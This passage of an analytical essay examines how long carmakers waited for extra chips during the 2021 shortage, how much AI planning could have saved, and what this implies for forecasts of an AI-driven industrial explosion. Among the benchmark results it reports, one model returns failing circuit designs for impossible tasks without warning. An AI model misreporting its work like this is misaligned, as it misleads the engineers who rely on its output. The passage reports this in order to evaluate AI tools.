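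The first route to more chips is a larger share of an existing production line, where making the wafers and packaging the chips takes 18 weeks. The best evidence on how long the decision takes is the two months between Harman running short in November 2020 and TSMC promising in January 2021 to prioritise car chips.

A second route is to move production to another fab. On top of the usual 18 weeks, the table allows six months for a change of site and a year for a change of manufacturer, the minimum in McKinsey's *Coping with the auto semiconductor shortage*. Trial wafers, packaging and reliability tests take up about 24 weeks of the added time. A new manufacturer also needs new masks, which add four weeks in the table. The table counts the rest as decision time. This overstates how much delay faster planning could have removed, because some of that time was probably spent repeating failed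 trials.

Tesla's programme suggests that a redesigned module takes about half a year. Tesla has not published how that time was divided, so the table splits it equally. The table also assumes that the replacement chips are in stock.

The last route is to add a new production line, which Burkacky and colleagues estimate takes 18 months (78 weeks) or more. If the line goes into a fab that carmakers have already approved, 65 of those weeks consist of a ten-month wait for machines, four weeks to install and tune them, and 18 weeks to make the first chips.

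| Route | Decision time *D* | Physical time *F* | Total, *s* = 1 | Total, *s* = 10 | Total, *s* unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger share of an existing line | 8 weeks | 18 | 26 | 19 | 18 |
| Another site, same chipmaker | 2 | 42 | 44 | 42 | 42 |
| Different foundry | 24 | 46 | 70 | 48 | 46 |
| Redesigned module | 13 | 13 | 26 | 14 | 13 |
| New line in an existing fab | 13 | 65 | 78 | 66 | 65 |

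With instant planning, chips from an existing line would have arrived in late May 2021 instead of mid-July. Instant planning would have saved the most time on a move to a different foundry, but those chips would still have arrived only in December. Planning ten times faster would have achieved 90% of the possible saving on every route, so planning a thousand times faster would have added very little.

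The redesign figure depends heavily on stock. If a chipmaker has to make the replacement chips, even an instant redesign takes 18 weeks.

The table also assumes that the supplier gets capacity as soon as everyone has agreed, but buyers without priority had to queue. Automotive World's *How to navigate prolonged electronics supply constraints* cites estimates by the manufacturer Jabil and the data firm Supplyframe that car chips took 40 to 60 weeks to arrive. Since making them takes about 18 weeks, the queue lasted 22 to 42 weeks. One buyer can shorten its own wait by negotiating faster, but if all buyers do so, the queue stays the same length.

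### What AI has achieved in this kind of engineering

Few people have measured *s* in real engineering work. *SDAD* (2026), a paper on software development with AI, cites an in-house study at Google in which three developers used a language model to help with 39 code migrations over a year. By the participants' own estimates, the work took about half as long as before, which would make *s* about 2. At that speed, moving a chip to a different foundry would take 58 weeks instead of 70, though none of the migrations involved chips.

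University researchers have tested AI more directly on firmware, though only in benchmarks. *EmbedAgent* (Xu and Zhong, 2025) found that the best model tested completed 29.4% of the tasks that involved moving code to ESP-IDF, the programming kit for a common family of microcontrollers. In *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, late 2026), models wrote firmware for six combinations of microcontroller and programming framework, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol passed 98.2% of 598 tasks at about three cents each. The two papers used different tasks, so comparing their scores gives only a rough sign of progress.

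Zhao and colleagues mainly found that models need to test their code on hardware, or on a good simulation of it. Without such testing, 99.7% of the models' programs compiled, but a fifth of those failed when run. In one task, a model set up a light sensor wrongly, so that it always reported zero ultraviolet light, which looks like a normal reading indoors. The model found the mistake only when it could change the simulated light and see that the reading stayed at zero.

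Those tests used hobby and general-purpose boards, and none involved a certified braking unit. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, came somewhat closer to a car's needs with five control tasks that included safety interlocks and outdated sensor readings. The best of the seven models they tested, GPT-5.4, still failed some runs, and they caution that simulation cannot replace tests on real devices.

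Changing a chip can also mean changing the operating system its software runs on. In *RealEmbedBench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 610 translations of code from one operating system to another, and the best model had an average pass rate of 78%. They stress that success depends on the direction of the move, but their most extreme example, a pass rate of 17%, comes from a single task. Between FreeRTOS and RT-Thread, the two systems with the most tasks, the best model passed about 79% in both directions.

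Even perfect firmware tools would have saved only part of the time a redesign took. Diess and Musk said in 2021 that rewriting the firmware took a few weeks. The whole redesign programme took about half a year.

Models are much weaker at adapting analogue circuits to a new process. *AnalogPortBench* (Rajabi, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on moving ten circuits from one process to another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed up to 93% of its attempts on simple circuits at the original supply voltage, but no more than 22% on harder ones. When models could see simulation results and try up to three times, the two strongest solved just over half of the feasible tasks.

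Four of the 54 tasks were physically impossible. Opus 5.5 usually identified them as impossible, but GPT-6.1 Sol did so in only 3 of 24 attempts and otherwise returned designs that missed the target, with no warning. If engineers failed to catch such a design before production, the fab would need about 12 more weeks of processing. The simulations also covered only typical transistors at 27°C, while a car chip has to work from well below freezing to over 100°C, and the researchers did not make any of the designs in silicon.

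Confidentiality is a further obstacle. *Towards Reliable AI-Assisted Analog Design* (2026) describes using custom scripts and a local optimiser to move an AI-generated circuit to a TSMC process, because the foundry's files could not be shared with the language model. A chipmaker running its own model on its own computers could avoid this problem.

Researchers at chipmakers have taken part in much of the work on fab scheduling, with modest results on realistic data. In *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs*, a team that included Infineon staff cut lateness by up to 4% and raised output by up to 1% in simulations based on a real fab's data. The same approach cut lateness by more than 10% on simplified fab models. The real fab was harder to improve partly because experts had already tuned its dispatching rules for each group of machines.

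Yeganeh and colleagues, working with STMicroelectronics, report a much larger simulated gain of 18% in throughput over a fab that processes lots in order of arrival. A simple rule that picks the shortest job first gave about 14%, and the difference between the two gains is within the margins of error.

AI can help yield most through analysis between one batch of wafers and the next. *SemiFA* (2026) describes a system that looks up a machine's recent alarms and the five most similar past defects, then ranks possible causes. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that answers engineers' questions about faults, with an optional document search that adds about three minutes. Such tools can shorten an investigation, but engineers must wait for another batch to confirm the cause.

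Predicting yield without making wafers would save more time, but simulations may not yet be realistic enough to replace trial wafers. *OpenYield* (2025) reviewed 45 recent papers on the yield of SRAM, a memory built into most microcontrollers, and found that over 85% used heavily simplified circuit models. The team behind the review is promoting its own, more realistic test platform, so it has an interest in this criticism.

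### Shortening the physical part

The formula treats *F* as fixed, but companies can change it. They can give one lot priority over others, start a step before an earlier one has finished, or shorten a test. The table shows the effect of these changes on two of the routes, in weeks of physical time.

| Change | Existing line | Another site, same chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 42 |
| Priority lots | 14½ | 35 |
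| Production wafers start with the trial wafers | 18 | 24 |
| Longest reliability test cut from six weeks to three | 18 | 39 |
| All three | 14½ | 17½ |

Instant planning would save two weeks on a move to another site. The three changes together would save more than 24 weeks, though each has a cost or a limit.

Fabs can speed up only a few wafer lots by giving them priority. McKinsey advised offering extra payments to speed up wafers when they make up less than 5% of production volume, which fits queueing calculations for priority lots, known as hot lots.

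Chipmakers use the term risk production for starting production before trial wafers pass their tests. The amount at risk can be small. If a wafer holds 2,000 microcontrollers and costs $3,000, then 50 wafers, or $150,000, would supply one chip each for 100,000 cars. At a profit of $2,000 per car, those cars would earn $200 million. The finished chips would wait in a warehouse until the tests were complete, so no driver would rely on an unproven part. However, the chipmaker or tier-1 supplier would lose the money if the trial failed, while most of the gain from a success would go to the carmaker. Better design checks could make risk production more attractive by raising the chance that the first wafers work, so faster or better analysis can indirectly shorten the time that physical steps take.

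Shorter tests are harder to justify. The car-chip standard already allows some tests to run faster at higher temperatures, but shortening them further with software that predicts wear would need evidence from years of driving. McKinsey suggested that carmakers relax some requirements, such as the temperature range, or buy consumer-grade chips and put them through extra tests. These changes could make sense for a display inside the cabin, but much less for a part beside the engine.

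Individual buyers could skip the wait by paying more. Fierce Sensors' *Chip crisis advice* reports that desperate manufacturers paid three times the normal price for chips to keep their lines moving. Most of these chips already existed, so another buyer usually went without. High prices may still have helped overall by encouraging firms that had over-ordered to sell their surplus.

### Acting earlier

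Faster planning shortens the wait for chips only by the time spent on decisions, whereas ordering earlier can remove the wait entirely. Suppose a carmaker builds 10,000 cars a week and each needs one microcontroller of a certain type. From mid-January 2021, its usual deliveries cover only 80% of its needs, and it has one week's stock. Extra chips from an existing line take 26 weeks with normal planning and 18 weeks with instant planning.

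| What the carmaker did | Cars lost | Lost profit at $2,000 per car |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for more chips in January 2021 | 42,000 | $84 million |
| Asked in January, with instant planning | 26,000 | $52 million |
| Asked in mid-November 2020, with normal planning | 26,000 | $52 million |
| Kept enough chips on order from mid-July 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| Held six months of stock | 0 | 0 |

Six months of stock would last two and a half years if deliveries fell to 80% of demand, and 26 weeks if they stopped completely.

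The carmaker would not know in advance which chips would run short, and a six-month stock of all of them would cost $130 million at S&P's figure of $500 of chips per car. If financing, storage and obsolescence come to 15% of that a year, keeping the stock would cost about $19.5 million a year, or $37.50 per car. It would pay for itself if a shortage like the one in the example happened at least once every four years or so. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that shocks severe enough to affect global production come slightly more often than that, but most of them are not chip shortages. If the carmaker stocked only the chips that are hardest to replace, and these made up a fifth of the value, the cost would fall to $7.50 per car and the stock would pay for itself with one such shortage in about 21 years.

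Keeping orders in place in 2020 would have been cheaper still. McKinsey estimated that the car industry's chip demand that year was about 15 percentage points below a pre-pandemic forecast. The industry bought about $41 billion of chips in 2019, according to Burkacky and colleagues, so sticking to the forecast would have left it with roughly $6 billion of extra chips. Holding them for a year would have cost about $900 million. Carmakers lost production of 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, or $19 billion in profit at $2,000 per vehicle, so the extra chips would have covered their holding cost if they had saved about one in 20 of those vehicles.

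This required carmakers to spend cash on chips they might not need soon, when their plants were shut and the sales outlook was, as McKinsey put it, "highly ambiguous". It did not require an accurate forecast of the rebound. An AI system could have done these sums in minutes, but so could an analyst with a spreadsheet. Managers would still have had to accept the risk, and their contracts gave them little reason to, because binding orders typically covered a few weeks to a few months and carmakers could cut orders at little cost.

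The whole economy would also have gained less than carmakers. Fabs were already nearly full, so keeping chips for cars would often have left fewer for computers or network equipment. Even if all carmakers took five years to build six months of stock, they would need about 10% more chips in each of those years, and chipmakers would have to add some of the capacity first.

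## Arguments from the shortage to AI-run industry

Instant planning could have cut a car-parts supplier's wait for extra microcontrollers from 26 weeks to 18, and no further. That result covers a single order, but some forecasters conclude from the shortage that industry will expand slowly however capable AI becomes. Others expect AI-run factories to double the economy's physical output about once a year.

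### The prize nobody claimed

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use the shortage most directly, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote the paper for an essay contest that defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. They estimate the chances of ten things that must all happen by 2043 and multiply them to get 0.4%. They give a 46% chance to one of the ten, that the world builds enough chip fabs and power plants in time.

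They call the time the chip industry takes to resolve shortages the "clearest proof" that new capacity takes years. By their figures, carmakers lost production of about 11 million vehicles and $210 billion of revenue in 2021, so anyone who could make extra chips stood to profit. The task looked easy, since cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips and don't need the newest processes. Chip companies had plenty of skilled staff but still could not meet demand in under three years. They conclude from this that the delay must lie in the tools and buildings, which take years of physical work. They concede that car chips in 2022 differ from AI chips in the 2030s, but expect the AI build-out to be far larger.

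The argument's weak point is that the $210 billion at stake was carmakers' revenue, and the missing chips would have sold for only a small fraction of it. Chipmakers expected the demand to pass, so they had little reason to build new lines for older types of chips. The three-year shortage therefore reflects both how long plants take to build and how little anyone offered to get them sooner, and car data alone cannot separate the two. Falling demand for phones and PCs also helped end the shortage, so its length does not measure construction time.

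The AI boom since 2024 is a cleaner test, because buyers have shared their gains with suppliers. Memory makers and the glass-cloth maker Nittobo have been able to charge far more, and some customers are helping to pay for their suppliers' new plants. Even so, the first large additions to capacity will arrive in 2027 or 2028. The boom is therefore better evidence for Allyn-Feuer and Sanders than the shortage they chose. The evidence is imperfect, since Nittobo and the memory makers hesitated to expand after earlier gluts, but high prices have not brought the wait for a new plant much below two years.

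The paper's overall estimate hardly depends on any of this. It would rise from 0.4% to 0.9% if the chance of building enough fabs and power plants were 100% instead of 46%.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

Some of the paper's assumptions about AI quickly became outdated. In early 2023 Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, was selling about $16 billion a year to data centres. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders projected 50% annual growth, which they called "blistering". That would have brought these sales to about $65 billion a year by mid-2026. In the quarter to July 2026 Nvidia sold $89 billion to data centres, according to Fortune, an annual rate of about $356 billion.

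Revenue overstates the physical growth. The paper prices Nvidia's older chip at about $16,000 and its successor, which is about the same size, at $30,000 to $40,000. It also estimates that Nvidia was using only about 0.5% of the world's most advanced wafers, so the company could in theory grow a hundredfold by taking capacity from phones and laptops. Carmakers also got their first extra chips in 2021 from existing production lines.

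According to the paper, a single company would probably find it hard to raise $100 billion for a speculative AI project. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Amazon alone planned to invest about $220 billion that year. Much of that money, however, is for data centres and warehouses that already have customers.

Robots have also become cheaper. The paper quotes $75,000 for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Entry-level rivals now cost about $1,600, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which cannot yet do much useful work.

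None of this makes a fab quicker to build, but it weakens another part of the argument, that capable AI will probably arrive late in the period and leave too few years for construction. If money and capable models arrive early, more years remain for building.

### A guess from inside a fab

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has tried to estimate how much physical limits would constrain chip production if AI did all office work at ten times human speed. The engineer guesses that world chip output would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year over the next two or three years, instead of 7%. After three years, output would be 27 to 30% higher than today, instead of 23%.

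The engineer bases the guess on what AI could and could not speed up. AI could find the causes of defects sooner, plan plants better and train technicians faster. It could not shorten the months a wafer spends in the fab or the month or so that concrete needs to reach full strength. Tuning a new advanced process has taken one to two years, because engineers must run real wafers, study the failures and run more. Humanoid robots would add little, since advanced fabs already run automatically apart from repairs. All of this fits the experience of 2021, but the engineer does not calculate the number from it. The engineer raises the normal growth rate by 20 to 30% and says openly that this is a guess from experience.

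The engineer's estimate treats extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns and come only from ASML, as the main bottleneck. It gives ASML's output as about 65 machines a quarter in one place and 65 a year in another. The yearly figure must be right, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give 40 to 55 for 2022 and expected about 60 for 2023. The figure hardly matters for car chips, because mature nodes do not need EUV.

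A larger problem is that the 7% baseline for growth in chip capacity reflects how much chipmakers choose to build, often with the last glut in mind. If AI made chips far more valuable, or if someone else took on the risk of a glut, the baseline would rise even if AI did not speed up planning.

### The case for a doubling every year

A few researchers ask how fast an economy could copy itself if it no longer needed human workers, whereas economists who study AI usually ask how much it adds to current growth.

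*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought labels a rough note, first estimates how much AI could raise the output of human workers. AI could coach each manual worker through a phone or camera, which might double output per worker. Running every firm as well as the best ones might triple output, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 12, which the note rounds to about ten.

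The shortage gives some reason to doubt that tenfold figure for chips. A fab running at 95% of capacity cannot make much more with better workers or managers, because its machines are busy. After the Renesas fire, labour was plentiful, but the line was still held up until its last machine arrived. The three factors may also overlap, since well-run firms tend to employ good workers and buy good equipment. The estimate fits construction, packaging and module assembly better, because labour limits output there more often.

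In the next stage, robots would build more robots. American manufacturers produce about 48 cents of value a year for each dollar of machines and buildings they own. If they reinvested all of it, this stock would double in about two years. Forethought suggests that abundant AI management might shorten the doubling time to a year or less.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses much finer data, the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries bought from the others. He replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, assumes the economy reinvests all its output, and calculates its fastest possible growth. Physical output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. The calculation assumes that AI can do all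 human work, but no new technology beyond that.

Getting there would take longer, because today's economy has few robots and too few machine tools to make many more. In a simpler model with 71 sectors, Binder finds that total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

### What construction delays do to growth

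Binder replies to the usual objections that delays postpone such growth without stopping it. A small calculation shows when this is true. Suppose each dollar of plant produces *v* dollars of new plant a year, and new plant starts working *L* years after someone pays for it. The growth rate *g* then satisfies:

*g* = *v* × exp(−*gL*)

Choose *v* so that output would double every year if plants appeared instantly.

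| Delay before new plant works | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| 1 year | 1.6 years | 85-fold |
| 2 years | 2 years | 32-fold |
| 3 years | 2.4 years | 18-fold |
| 4 years | 2.7 years | 12-fold |

A three-year delay, about what TSMC's Kumamoto plant took from announcement to volume production, makes growth much slower than it would be with no delay. But if every plant in the economy took that long, output would still rise 18-fold in a decade, while today's economy takes about twenty years to double. The calculation overstates output because it ignores wear and assumes that people consume nothing, but the pattern, in which delays slow growth yet leave it much faster than today's, supports Binder.

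Very fast growth in an AI-run economy would require builders to order every kind of plant in the right proportions, years ahead. Suppose most plants take a year to build and chip fabs take three. If the economy doubles every 1.6 years, a chipmaker would have to start building now for demand nearly four times today's, and guess which chips customers would want. In 2020 carmakers misjudged a much smaller change. An AI that planned the whole build-out might do better because it would know its own future orders, whereas carmakers' suppliers did not know what carmakers would order. That advantage would shrink if many rival firms and countries each ran their own AI and competed for the same machines.

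### Whether the tables can see a shortage of one chip

Input-output tables track whole industries, but the 2021 shortage was of particular products within one industry. Car assembly lines stopped because they lacked the right types of chips, even though chipmakers were selling record numbers of car chips. Binder does not say how his tables classify chips. The US industry codes behind them have a single category for semiconductors, which covers processors, memory, microcontrollers, diodes and solar cells. If his 71-sector model uses the government's standard list, it groups chips with computers and other electronic goods.

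Within such a category, a surplus of one chip offsets a shortage of another. Suppose the economy needs 100 processors and 100 microcontrollers, and its fabs make 150 processors and 50 microcontrollers. The category totals are 200 chips needed and 200 made, but half the products that need a microcontroller can't be finished. The calculated growth rate is therefore the rate for an economy that always makes the right mix of chips, or can correct the mix without loss.

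Binder reports that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computer chips would not change the growth rate much, because they are a small part of total output. If chips are that cheap relative to everything else, an economy could build far more capacity for every type of chip than it expects to need and leave some of it idle. The same policy would have benefited carmakers in 2021, but not the chipmaker that owned the idle line. Cheap AI labour does not by itself solve that incentive problem, though a single owner of the whole supply chain could.

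### Turning car plants into robot plants

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which a rapid build-out begins in 2028. The United States and China open special economic zones, where a superhuman AI plans production and governments waive red tape. By the end of the year, converted factories make a million robots a month. The scenario is based on the conversion of car plants to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. It assumes that an AI could manage the change about five times faster, which Kokotajlo and colleagues call a reasonable guess in their notes.

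The wartime record is impressive. The table uses growth rates from Denain and Rivière, and the last column converts them into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 13 months |
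| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 5 months |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

The output of a particular product has doubled in six months under ordinary human managers. But those governments took plants, workers and materials away from civilian goods, so the table shows reallocation on a huge scale and is weak evidence of how fast a whole economy can grow. In 2021 governments only asked for chips, and TSMC reallocated one or two per cent of its output. Synthetic rubber, which had no existing industry to convert, took four years to build up from almost nothing.

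Denain and Rivière found that an American car plant can change over to a new product in 6 to 10 months, and that building a new plant takes 6 to 9 months in China at best and two years or more in most Western countries. A converted plant also needs parts. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest part they found is the precision reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast spin into enough force to move a joint. The world makes about three million of one type a year, and a humanoid robot needs six of them, so current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

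A million robots a month would need 24 times that supply if they were all humanoids. *AI 2027* includes many kinds of robot, so the true multiple is smaller. Denain and Rivière think 5 to 10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years after a sudden jump in demand, if reducer makers expand aggressively. They assume people run the expansion. The *AI 2027* scenario works only if its fivefold speed-up applies to gear makers and their toolmakers as well as to the plants that assemble the robots.

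Another argument in the scenario is that a modern car plant makes about its own weight in cars in less than a year, so a robotic economy might copy itself that fast. But most of the cars' weight is steel and other material from factories elsewhere, which the comparison leaves out. Plants of this kind also stood idle in 2021 because they lacked chips weighing a few grams. Binder's tables are the better argument because they at least count the suppliers.

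Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that superintelligent AI would learn to control robots very quickly, but that building enough of them would be "more of a bottleneck". He expects that AI would at first hire millions of unskilled people and coach them by phone. Labour-intensive steps such as packaging and assembly would gain most from this.

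### Governments that pay for speed

A determined state might not accept the timetable that private firms accepted in 2021. In Forethought's podcast discussion *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill consider whether authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial build-out, even if they lost the race to develop AGI. Binder adds that a ban on the robots would be hard to sustain, because any country that allowed them would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

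Spending more can shorten build times, up to a point. Forethought estimates that doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster than now, at very large extra cost. It expects the extra cost to be small if doubling takes two years.

The record since 2021 fits the milder case. China spent heavily on chipmaking equipment, but that spending still took years to turn into capacity. Japan's government had no power to compel toolmakers after the Renesas fire. A government with that power could put one plant first in the queue, but it could not do so for every plant at once.

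A state can do more to take on the financial risk of adding chip capacity than to speed up construction. It can pay for idle production lines, guarantee purchases for ten years and order machines before anyone knows which chips will run short. Private buyers in 2021 had the money for some of this, but each would have been paying for something that also benefited its rivals. The state would still have to act before the shortage began.

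### New products and existing parts

Carmakers in 2021 were trying to keep making cars they had already designed. A company starting to make robots has more freedom in its designs but fewer existing resources to rely on.

Engineers designing a new robot can choose plentiful parts from the start. They can use a microcontroller with a short lead time because they have no old circuit board to fit or firmware to rewrite. They can also design around a scarce mechanical part. Denain and Rivière point out that early jobs in warehouses and light manufacturing do not need a full robotic hand, and that simple grippers have done precise work with good software. Tesla had some of this freedom in 2021, but its redesigns still took months.

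The new company lacks approved suppliers. It can buy chips that have already qualified for use in cars, so it doesn't need to repeat the 1,000-hour tests. But it needs gears, screws and sensors in quantities nobody has ordered before, so it has to find new manufacturers, try their parts and wait while they learn to make them reliably. LG Innotek took years to work up to making the most difficult substrates. The new company also has no established relationship with suppliers when they begin to ration, although AI firms have shown that a high enough price can make up for that.

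Size matters more than novelty. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders illustrate this with rough waiting times for AI chips:

| Number of chips wanted | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| 10 | Seconds, from a data centre that already has them |
| 1,000 | Weeks to months |
| 100,000 | Months to years |
| 10 million | 3 to 5 years, for new fabs and the tools inside them |

The same applies to the chips in a robot. Suppose each robot needs 50 microcontrollers, about as many as a car. A million robots a year would then use about 1% as many microcontrollers as the world's carmakers do, and foundries could supply them by moving a few orders. Twelve million robots would need 14% as many, which other buyers would notice. A hundred million would need more than all the cars made each year, and chipmakers would have to build new fabs. A fast start to robot production would therefore be weak evidence that it can keep growing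 at that speed.

### Claims about months and claims about decades

The shortage is most relevant to forecasts of industrial change in less than a year or two. It provides measurements of how long ordinary orders, transfers and repairs took when people were in a hurry. Anyone forecasting that chip output will multiply within a year has to explain which of those steps AI would remove, or why the new products would not need them. This is a problem for the first year of *AI 2027*, and for any forecast that the tenfold gain will come quickly in factories already short of machines. It is much less of a problem for Binder's transition, which takes several years.

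The shortage provides little evidence about how far AI-run industry could grow over ten years. Chipmakers finished most new plants within about four years of starting them, even when they had doubts about demand, so a decade allows two or three rounds of building. Forecasts for the 2030s depend far more on whether AI can do skilled physical work and whether governments allow it. The shortage also does not test claims about software. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. In the AI 2027 scenario, better algorithms get around the first kind of limit by using the same chips more efficiently, and the shortage of car chips is not evidence for or against that.

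The gap between sceptics and enthusiasts is also narrower over these longer periods than it first appears. A sceptic in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects 10 to 20 years between a fully capable humanoid prototype and 100 million or more good, cheap robots. The middle of Denain and Rivière's plausible range is 7.5 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030, three years after demand jumps. If output then doubled every one to two years, the total built would pass 100 million six to eight years after the jump in demand.
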